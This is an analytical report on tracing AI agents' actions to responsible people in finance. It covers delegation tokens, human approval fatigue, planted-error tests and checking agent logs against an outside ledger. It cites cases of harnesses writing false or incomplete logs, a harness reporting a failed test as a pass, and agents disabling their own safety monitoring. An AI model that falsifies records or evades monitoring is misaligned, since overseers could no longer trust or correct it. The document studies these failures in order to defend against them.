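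If a fund manager at the firm decides to buy 50,000 shares and an algorithm chooses when and where to buy them, the report contains the manager's code in the field for the decision and the algorithm's code in the field for the execution. When a trader and an algorithm both shape the execution, the firm reports the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance, which leaves it some room to choose. If a second algorithm had picked the stock, both fields would contain algorithm codes and neither would identify a person. Britain kept the two fields when it left the EU. British and EU regulators have been reviewing transaction reports to make them cheaper, so the details may change.

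An algorithm's code is useful only if someone is accountable for the algorithm. A companion EU regulation, 2017/589, requires a person designated by senior management to authorise each deployment of a trading algorithm and each substantial update. Since January 2017, FINRA has required the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a firm's stock-trading algorithms, and those who supervise that work day to day, to register as securities traders, which normally means passing an exam. A regulator who has the algorithm's code can therefore ask the firm who authorised the version that was running that day, but must rely on the accuracy of the firm's own records for the answer.

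### Borrowed and shared identifiers

Violations of the one-person rule range from careless to suspicious. CME Group's *NOTICE OF SUMMARY ACTION* (2021) found that the trading firm Virtu had used the same operator IDs across several shifts for two quarters. An investigator could have traced an order to a group of IDs but not to the person on duty. The fine was $6,000. Shome's *CME Fines Grand International Futures $500,000 for ID Rule Violations* (2022) reported that Grand International Futures paid that amount for violating the ID rule for more than a year.

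A borrowed ID can also hide a scheme, because one person trading with themselves looks like two unrelated traders. In *NOTICE OF DISCIPLINARY ACTION* (2023), CME Group disciplined a trader under both the ID rule and the ban on prearranged trades, which the two sides agree on privately instead of competing in the market. The trader settled without admitting or denying the findings. The firm can be held responsible too. CME Group's *NOTICE OF DISCIPLINARY ACTION* (2024) against Wing Fung Futures cites both the ID rule and a failure to supervise employees and agents.

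### Why agents blur the identifiers

The easiest way to give an agent access to a system is to let it use its owner's login. The system then records "chen" both when Chen places an order and when A7 does. CME Group similarly lets a person use one operator ID for manual and automated orders if each order carries the right flag. But an agent that operates a web page by clicking buttons can look just like a person to the system that receives the clicks, so only the firm would know which flag to set.

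An agent that shares its owner's login can also do everything the owner can. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a physician's agent that logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and gives it the whole file, including a video that it can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the physician overlooks the agent's standard caveat.

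Agents that start other agents add more steps between the person and the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, an orchestrator agent that plans the work, the sub-agents it starts, and the tools. Different parties may request the task, choose the action and hold the credentials, and a sub-agent may have its own credentials. The review found few documented deployments in which a person could reliably trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human had delegated, and contest it afterwards.

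Credentials can also remain valid after the task is finished. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the web pages that ask users whether one app may read their data in another, was designed to let apps keep their access while the user is away. This is convenient for a calendar app, but if Chen authorises an agent in January and changes departments in March, the agent may still be acting in Chen's name in June. The log would then attribute the agent's actions to someone who no longer knows it exists.

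### Authenticated delegation

South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, an extension of OAuth. Before carrying out a request, a tool could check whether the request came from an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether that person allowed the action. The extension uses three tokens, which are signed digital statements.

Chen first signs in to an identity provider, which issues an *ID token* about Chen, as it would for an everyday login. Chen then registers A7 with the same provider, which issues an *agent-ID token* containing A7's unique identifier and, if useful, its capabilities and limitations. Finally, Chen signs a *delegation token* that authorises A7 to act. This token refers to the other two, for example by including their fingerprints, and should have an expiry time or an address where tools can check whether Chen has revoked it.

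When A7 asks a brokerage system to place an order, the system verifies the signature and checks that the delegation token matches a valid token for Chen and another for A7. If a different agent presented Chen's delegation token, that agent's own ID token would not match.

The delegation token can also contain limits. South and colleagues argue that plain-language limits are too ambiguous to enforce by themselves, so a language model should translate them into exact rules for Chen to review. An instruction such as "only trade for the usual client" might become a rule that permits orders only for account 4417. Ordinary software could then enforce the rule even if a malicious document had misled the agent.

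### From the user to the tool

A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, reaches a similar result mostly by combining existing standards. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, call the combination the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). By September 2026 a working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* page. It remains a work in progress, and nobody has to follow it.

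At the centre of AIMS is an authorization server, which issues permissions called grants. A grant specifies what an agent may do and who allowed it. When an agent acts for a user, the process runs as follows:

1. Chen gives A7 a task, and A7 works out which tools it needs.
2. A7 sends Chen to the authorization server. Chen signs in there, preferably with a passkey, and approves the access that A7 requested.
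3. The server gives A7 a code. A7 proves its own identity with a short-lived credential and trades the code for an access token.
4. A7 presents the token to the tool. One field of the token identifies A7 and another identifies Chen, while others specify which tool the token is for and what it permits.
5. The tool checks the token and carries out the request. If it needs a further service, it gets a new token for that service instead of passing on the old one.

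A7 never receives Chen's password, and the language model inside A7 never receives any credentials, so a malicious web page can't make the model reveal them.

Each agent has exactly one identifier, which stays the same while its short-lived credentials expire and renew automatically. This limits the damage if a credential is stolen, but renewal doesn't require Chen to confirm that the task is still going on. The grant itself therefore needs an end date, or somebody has to revoke it. The draft requires tools to stop accepting a token once they are notified that it is no longer valid.

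Under AIMS, a "yes" in the harness's own window does not by itself authorise an action. If an action needs explicit confirmation, the authorization server can send a request to Chen's phone and receive the answer directly. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows why this matters with an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve a grant for every external email with an attachment. For one email, the server's log shows that a user named Alvarez approved a grant for that recipient and attachment four seconds before delivery. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete, the second email broke the policy, even if Alvarez did click yes.

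The approval in A7's original log, `user=chen ... yes`, is of the weaker kind, because the harness collected it and wrote it down.

AIMS also lets an agent, such as a nightly job that checks prices, obtain a token on its own behalf rather than a user's. The tool's record then identifies the agent, and a regulator has to find the responsible person somewhere else. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, adapts AIMS for platforms that host many agents for each customer. Every agent gets an identifier that the platform never reassigns, and the platform vouches for its agents, so nobody has to register each new one with the authorization server. This is practical when one agent starts fifty others. But the identifier is opaque, so the owner of a tool would probably have to ask the platform or its customer who was responsible for the agent.

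### A payment by a second agent

Suppose Chen asks A7 to pay invoice 311, a bill for $4,800 from a data supplier called Vega. A7 can't make payments, so it passes the job to P3, the firm's payments agent. The firm also requires Ruiz, who works in finance, to approve any payment above $1,000. If the firm has set everything up well, it ends up with these records:

| Record | Written by | Agent | Person | Refers to |
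|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant G-61, pay invoice 311 | Authorization server | A7 | Chen | – |
| Request Q-7, from A7 to P3 | P3's harness | A7 | Chen | G-61 |
| Approval V-12 | Authorization server | P3 | Ruiz | G-61 |
| Token T-2, for the payment service | Authorization server | P3, acting for A7 | Chen | G-61, V-12 |
| Payment 9917, $4,800 to Vega | Payment service | P3 | Chen | T-2 |

An investigator who starts from the payment can follow T-2 back to G-61 and V-12, and from there to Chen and Ruiz, much as one can use the CAT to trace a trade to a customer's order. The token exchange standard has an optional field for the acting party, which can also hold earlier parties, so T-2 can list both agents. The firm itself would have to set up the references in the last column. Zhao leaves the question of responsibility in chains of delegating agents for future work.

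The chain breaks most easily at P3. A payments agent is likely to have a standing permission of its own, and using it is simpler than exchanging Chen's token for a new one. If P3 did that, the payment service would record P3 but no person. G-61 would still show that Chen had allowed A7 to have the invoice paid, but only the log of P3's harness would connect the grant to the payment. If that log left out the request from A7, an investigator would have to match the grant to the payment by time and amount.

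If A7 instead shared its own token with P3 and the payment service accepted it, the record would suggest that A7 had made the payment and would omit P3. If the firm uses one login for all its payments, the bank can confirm that $4,800 went to a particular account but can't identify either agent or either person.

An unbroken chain can also be misleading. If grant G-61 had covered all of Vega's invoices with no end date, a payment two years later would still lead to Chen, who might have left the firm by then. An investigator would look further if a link were missing, but might accept Chen's name without checking whether the grant was out of date.

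### Four people behind one action

Now suppose the $4,800 went to a thief. A forged email had announced new bank details for Vega, and P3 had used them. At least four people had some control over what happened:

| Role | Person | What they controlled | Where to find their name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configured the agent | Osei | Whether P3 accepts new bank details from an email | P3's configuration history |
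| Gave the task | Chen | Which invoice to pay | Grant G-61 |
| Approved the action | Ruiz | Whether this payment went out | Approval V-12 |
| Owns the process | Malik | Whether to use an agent, and what checks and staff it gets | The firm's list of responsibilities |

The payment records lead to Chen and Ruiz, but the name on a payment isn't enough to decide who is at fault. Chen did nothing wrong by asking the firm to pay a genuine bill. Ruiz may be at fault if the approval screen showed that the bank details had changed that morning. If it showed only "Vega, $4,800", the fault lies more with Osei, who let P3 rely on the email, or with Malik, who may have rejected a request for a second check.

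Financial rules usually cover one or two of these roles. CME Group's operator ID identifies the person monitoring a system, who may be none of the four. The EU's reports separate the decision from the execution, and its algorithm rules add the person who authorised the deployment. For agents, a single "responsible person" field would force the firm to choose a name before anyone knew what had gone wrong. Recording each role separately would be better, even where one person holds several. The log also needs P3's version number, so that an investigator can find out whose configuration was running that day.

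### Does naming someone create a scapegoat?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Requiring a named person for every agent could put many people in this position. A firm could name a junior employee just to complete its forms, and a regulator short of time could punish whoever was named.

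CME Group's rule only partly avoids this. It keeps firms from naming someone who wasn't watching the system, and it requires anyone who monitors a system alone for long periods to be able to demonstrate an effective way of doing so. But a firm can still name a night-shift employee who is allowed to switch the system off but has no say in how it works.

Identifying the person closest to a failure can explain little about it, as the case of the trading firm Knight Capital shows. In the summer of 2012, a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On August 1, the old code on that server sent a flood of unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work. It charged only the firm, which paid $12 million. The technician's name would have helped investigators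 establish what had happened, but punishing the technician would not have fixed the lack of a procedure.

Leaving names out would not protect people in that position either. Investigators would have fewer witnesses, and managers could more easily blame the software. The objection is strong against a rule that requires one name and treats that person as the culprit, but much weaker if the record covers all four roles and includes what each person had the power to change or stop. A junior employee could then use the record in their own defence. If Ruiz had to approve 900 payments on the day of the theft, the log would be evidence against Malik and the firm.

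## When a recorded approval does not show supervision

FINRA requires its members to record supervision as well as trading. Under Rule 3110, a registered principal (a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam) must review the firm's securities transactions, and the firm must keep written evidence of the review. For emails and other messages, that evidence must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem. Under the rule, merely opening a message is not a sufficient review.

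Software can fill in the name, message and date whenever someone clicks a button, and a harmless message requires no further record. A careful review that found no problem therefore leaves the same entry as a click by someone who read nothing.

### Signatures without reviews

In December 2018 FINRA fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm $10 million for weak controls on money laundering. The firm used software that flagged suspicious wire transfers for analysts to investigate. FINRA found, among other failings, that analysts often closed these alerts without properly investigating them or without documenting what they had done. It said the firm had put too few resources into the work. Anyone who counted closed alerts would have thought the analysts were keeping up. Neither the count nor the files would have distinguished an analyst who investigated thoroughly but wrote nothing down from one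 who didn't investigate.

Interactive Brokers, which paid FINRA $15 million in 2020 over similar failures, was also short-staffed. An employee had warned a supervisor that the team was struggling to review surveillance reports on time.

FINRA's rules require a principal to approve each customer who wants to trade options. In 2021 FINRA found that Robinhood had relied on programs to approve customers, with only limited oversight by principals. The programs, known inside the firm as "option account approval bots", approved some customers who were under 21 but claimed more than three years' experience of trading options, and on paper their accounts looked like any other approved accounts.

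Outside the securities industry, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage testified to signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one a minute over 21 eight-hour days. Many were affidavits swearing to personal knowledge of the loan, which the employee did not have. After such testimony became national news in 2010, lenders suspended foreclosures in many states.

Health insurance has a more extreme case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had already picked out claims where the treatment did not match the diagnosis on a list, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the process was a simple check of billing codes, carried out after patients had received their treatment. That may justify using the software, but it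 does not justify the doctors' signatures, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and 1.2 seconds is too short for a review.

### How people approve the actions of agents

An AI agent can ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about its coding agent, describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that an agent's user is trying to finish a job while also judging whether each step is safe. They argue that long use of such systems weakens the skills needed for oversight.

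Anthropic's February 2026 study of millions of interactions found that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Blockchain News reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Those interruptions are a sign of supervision that would not appear in a count of approvals.

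Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and that 62% of users have at some point turned the requests off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been approving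 quickly from the start.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own files were at risk might have done better. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans send actions to an automated check by default instead of asking the user. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. It did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Logs of sessions that use the check may contain hardly any human approvals, so they would be poor evidence of human supervision even if the sessions were safer.

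Evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes halved to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the change.

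Even people who review code carefully can be careless about approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who knew of none.

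Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not contain enough information for a sound decision (six reports involved both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but permits whatever code is in that file. A more attentive user would therefore not always have helped. People post such reports when something has gone wrong, so the counts don't measure how often approval fails.

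### Measures of review

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard way for financial firms to state how much an agent may do on its own and what controls it. A firm's claim about an agent's autonomy would fail if the approval logs showed "reflexive acceptance". Several measures could help a regulator recognise it, but all of them can mislead:

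| Measure | How a careful reviewer could look bad | How a careless reviewer could look good |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Has watched the agent all morning and needs only two seconds | Leaves the request open during lunch |
| Rejection rate | Supervises an agent that rarely makes mistakes | Rejects a few requests at random |
| Edit rate | Gets requests that need no changes | Changes a word here and there |
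| Requests for information | Already has everything on the screen | Clicks "details" and reads nothing |
| What the screen showed | Has a poor screen but checks the facts in another system | Has a full screen and ignores it |
| Planted errors | Misses an error that experts would argue about | Has learned what the tests look like |

*Time to decide* is most useful for proving that a review could not have happened. Suppose Ruiz, who approves payments, receives 400 requests in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each request if Ruiz takes no breaks and does nothing else. If 20 of the requests need ten minutes each, the other 380 get about 44 seconds each. At 900 requests a day, the average would be 32 seconds.

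Whether 72 seconds is enough depends on the request and on what the reviewer can see. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

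| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

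All of these times fit within 72 seconds. But the volunteers made only a dozen decisions, and even with the full log they approved a third of the unsafe requests. The table also suggests that what the screen showed matters a great deal, although the gap between the last two rows is small enough to be chance. A record of the screen shows what the reviewer could have known, such as whether Ruiz could see that Vega's bank details had changed.

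More information does not always help people check an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display designed for that purpose and found that it made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

A measure of review time also depends on when it starts. Yu and colleagues found that the median time between the submission of code and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. Most of that time was probably spent waiting in a queue. It would be more useful to measure from the moment the request appeared on the reviewer's screen, though this would still include breaks.

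Counting clicks and keystrokes would not fix this. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 people working with a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. People who found and fixed the defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the fix. They spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, but they did not type faster or move the cursor more. Gaze data from smart glasses and heart data from watches did not reliably show who would find the defect either, so a self-regulator would have little reason to demand such intrusive monitoring.

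*Rejection rates* are hard to interpret without knowing how many requests should have been rejected. If four of Ruiz's 400 requests are bad and Ruiz rejects only those four, the rejection rate is 1%. A colleague who rejects 12 of the same 400 at random looks stricter, with a rate of 3%, but will usually catch none of the bad ones. For the same reason, the 97% approval rate for Claude Code is much weaker evidence about attention than the experiment with dangerous commands.

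*Edits and requests for information* are better evidence of supervision when they are specific. If Ruiz asks why a supplier's account number has changed, the question shows that Ruiz noticed the change. A firm that counted questions without reading them would miss this evidence. A reviewer who stops asking questions while the agent and the work stay the same has probably stopped checking, but agents rarely stay the same for long, which makes this trend harder to interpret.

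### Planting errors

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch mistakes is to plant some. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using software that inserts an image of a gun or knife into the scan of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. Someone could similarly mix fake requests that should be rejected into an agent's real ones, provided that approving a fake never leads to a real action.

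If a reviewer catches all 59 planted errors, one can say with 95% confidence that the reviewer's miss rate is below about 5%, though not that it is zero. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 5% would have a 0.95^59 chance of catching all 59, or just under 5%. A reviewer who misses one error would have to catch 92 out of 93 to support the same claim.

If a firm makes 1% of requests fake, running 59 tests takes about 15 working days at 400 requests a day and about seven months at 40. Over seven months, both the agent and the reviewer may have changed. Firms could pool results from several reviewers to get an answer sooner, but the average can hide a reviewer who catches nothing.

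The result also applies only to errors like the planted ones. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, but the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. A firm that chose its own tests could pick easy ones, so an outside auditor or the self-regulator should choose the tests.

When a planted error is very subtle, people may disagree about the right answer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model judge 125 agent actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, and the three agreed only moderately. Simulated reviewers are a rough guide to real ones, but a regulator could hardly punish someone for approving an action that a reasonable colleague would also have approved. Planted errors therefore have to be fairly clear, which makes them a better test of attention than of judgment.

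Planting errors also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people who searched cluttered images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers who see a planted error every hour will probably be more alert than reviewers who see one real error a year, so their scores will overstate how well they would do without the tests. If the tests continue, though, the extra alertness is a benefit.

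The alertness that a test produces may not last long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that occasional surprise tests spread over the year would do less to keep reviewers alert than regular ones.

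### Approving each action or a batch

A firm can ask a person to approve each action or a bounded batch, which is either a fixed list of actions or a set of actions within fixed limits. Approving each action lets the reviewer stop any of them before it does harm. But routine requests use up the reviewer's attention, and the reviewer may never see the actions' combined effect. In the report.csv example, the harm came from the combination of copying the rows and sending the file.

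A simulation by Turan illustrates how asking for approval too often can let more dangerous actions through. It models a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The simulation assumes fatigue rather than measuring it, so the percentages mean little, but the same effect would occur with any reviewer who tires quickly enough.

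Splitting the 400 payments into ten batches of 40 still leaves Ruiz 72 seconds per payment. Batching helps only if Ruiz can review the routine payments together. Suppose software confirms that 380 of the payments match an order and go to a bank account the firm has used before. Ruiz spends an hour checking the totals and a sample of these, then divides the other seven hours among the 20 exceptions, which allows 21 minutes for each. The payment to the thief who posed as Vega would be among the exceptions because the bank details were new. But if the software failed to flag new bank details, that payment would go out with the routine ones on a single click.

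A user can approve some actions after the agent has taken them but before they become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user sees a list of changed and deleted files, which is easier to judge than a string of commands. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before while asking the user fewer questions. The method doesn't work for a payment or a leaked password, which nobody can take back, so the system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files.

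Some evidence suggests that people give more thought to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, though the gap may partly reflect that rejecting a plan is a normal way of asking for a better one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also found that most products give users the least information when asking them to approve single commands, often showing just the command on one line. It warns against "always allow" permissions, which reduce fatigue but quietly widen what the agent may do by approving an open-ended set of future actions.

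Bounded batches therefore seem better for routine, reversible actions, and individual approval for unusual or permanent ones. A regulator who only counted approvals would push firms to approve even routine actions individually, since 400 clicks look like more supervision than one hour spent on a list and seven on the exceptions.

### Performing to the measure

People who know how they will be judged tend to produce whatever the judge counts. If a self-regulator required at least 30 seconds per approval, reviewers would leave requests open for 31 seconds, or the firm's software would add the delay for them. If it expected a 3% rejection rate, reviewers would reject 3% of requests. Time, rejections, edits and questions are therefore poor targets, but they are more useful for deciding whom to examine. An examiner who finds a reviewer with a median approval time of two seconds can then look at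 the screens and the requests before drawing any conclusion.

Planted errors are harder to game, because the easiest way to catch them should be to look for errors. But a reviewer who rejects everything also catches all 59, so the self-regulator would also have to count wrongly rejected requests, as Hossain and colleagues did. Their volunteers approved somewhat fewer safe requests when they had more information. Reviewers could also learn to recognize the tests or warn each other about them, so the tests would have to look like real requests and change often, which makes them expensive to write.

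A firm under pressure to show good scores might also game the tests by moving its best people to the reviews that the regulator tests, or by holding tests on quiet days. Running tests at random times, including at the end of a long shift, would make this harder.

### What the approver understood

No log can record what a person understood, and asking the reviewer does not reliably show it either. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who missed a hidden defect rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Having reviewers sign a statement that says "I have reviewed and understood this action" would record the same misplaced confidence.

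A firm could test understanding more directly by occasionally asking a reviewer, right after an approval, where the money is going or what will change. Correct answers would be good evidence that the reviewer understood that approval, and weaker evidence about the others. An authorization server can prove that Ruiz, and not the harness, approved the payment, but it can't prove that Ruiz understood what the approval would do.

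## Checking an agent's log against a record it did not write

Every measure of how well Ruiz reviewed a payment depends on the log being true. If the harness recorded a two-second review as lasting two minutes, an examiner who had only the log would credit Ruiz with the full two minutes. Vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as the answer, commonly using a hash chain. A hash chain exposes later changes to a log, but it doesn't reveal entries that were false or missing from the start.

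### How a hash chain exposes an edit

In a hash chain, the harness calculates a fingerprint, or hash, for each entry from the entry's own text plus the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries about the Vega payment, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10, request to pay Vega $4,800, bank details changed today | 0000 | 7c1e |
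| 2 | 14:02:14, Ruiz approves | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | 14:02:15, payment sent | b93a | 40d7 |

Suppose a week later someone at the firm deletes "bank details changed today" from entry 1 to make the approval look less careless. The hash of entry 1 becomes e52f, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e. An examiner who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

A firm that controls the whole log can repair the chain. It puts e52f into entry 2, which changes that entry's hash, then puts the new hash into entry 3. The chain is valid again and ends in, say, 9ab0. A computer could do the same for a million entries in seconds.

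The remedy is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash that the firm sends to another party when it logs an entry or at set intervals. If a self-regulator received 40d7 as the hash of entry 3 on the day of the payment, a chain in which entry 3 has the hash 9ab0 can't be the one the firm had then. One checkpoint covers every earlier entry, so a firm could send one hash an hour instead of one per entry, but it could then rewrite anything logged since the last checkpoint undetected.

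If P3 made another payment that afternoon and the harness never logged it, the three entries would be the same as before, their hashes would agree, and the checkpoint would match. The chain would also be valid if the harness had written "Ruiz approves" when Ruiz had only closed the window. A hash chain can detect later changes to the log, but not events that were never logged or entries that were false when written.

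For *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues made a coding harness write false logs in 28 runs. Half the logs left out a reply from the model, and the other half included a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

They also had a language model read the public source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. It found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent, and a model from another vendor found none either. The best three frameworks kept a log that the software only added to, but that same software ran the agent.

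Logs can also lose content without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the logs, nearly all because of such rejections. The rejected calls never ran, so omitting them hid only what the agent tried to do. A regulator would still want to know if it had tried to email out a customer list.

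### Whether a careful reader can tell

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers could spot a false log by reading it closely. The readers were models from three vendors and a panel of 20 people. They saw 115 logs from coding tasks, each in its original form and in a version altered in one place, but never the two side by side. Three people on the panel read each log, and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
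|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered logs. If 10 logs in 1,000 were altered, it would flag eight or nine of them along with about 416 unaltered ones, so only 2% of its flags would be correct. Claude would flag about five altered logs and 50 unaltered ones, so 9% of its flags would be correct. These rates apply to careful alterations, and clumsy ones would be easier to notice.

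Omissions were even harder to detect than other changes. When asked directly whether a log was a faithful account, Claude said no for 7 of 14 logs that lacked a reply and for 5 of 13 faithful ones. A stronger model might do better on other changes, but no reader can find an omission that leaves no trace in the remaining text.

Reading logs is still worthwhile. With the log, the three models identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code. Each model also had to quote the passages behind its answer and state whether anything other than the agent's own words supported them. The models claimed such support 18 to 55 percentage points more often than they had it. A self-regulator that used a model to read its members' logs would therefore often get the right diagnosis, but the model would be far too confident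 in the evidence for it.

### A ledger outside the harness

A harness must exchange text with the model, run programs and change files to do its work, regardless of what it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues recorded this activity from outside the harness. A relay between the harness and the model copied every request and reply, and a separate record listed every program that started and every file that changed. They stored both records in a ledger that the harness could not write to. The ledger had its own hash chain and checkpoints from a public time-stamping service.

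They then compared the ledger with the log in both directions, counting anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the log as an invention or a changed entry. An auditor who only checked that each log entry had happened would never find SWE-agent's missing tool calls.

For the main test, the researchers fixed the rules for the comparison before running any agents. The comparison found 64 of 66 altered logs and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean ones. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of the clean logs, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls. With no false alarms in 84 logs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5%, at 95% confidence. When the researchers later applied the same rules to two more harnesses, they found 52 of 56 alterations and had no false alarms on 56 clean logs.

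This clean result took preparation, because harnesses put some text in their logs that they never send to the model, such as notes on their own operation, and the comparison has to ignore it. In an earlier test, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean logs when it used only the exceptions the researchers had listed beforehand. After they read some of those logs and extended the list, it flagged one. A self-regulator would need a list for every harness its members used and would have to update it as the products changed. A dishonest firm could also use any of these exceptions to hide something.

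The researchers also tested that danger by giving a model the rules and asking it to get false entries past them. Over two rounds, 35 of 100 attempts got past the original rules, all through the same gap. A one-line fix after the first round stopped all 50 attempts in the second, but it also raised a few false alarms on one harness's clean logs.

Recording at both points helped when a harness reported a failed software test as a pass, both to the model and in the log. The copy of the model's traffic contained the same false result, but the record of programs showed the failure in all 11 cases.

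The person who runs the ledger could still falsify it, so the researchers asked the model's provider for its own stored copies of the 708 model calls in the main test. Every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. Such a copy is good evidence when it exists, but a self-regulator could not count on having one unless the provider agreed to keep it.

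An outside record also has to be beyond the agent's reach. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while doing their tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

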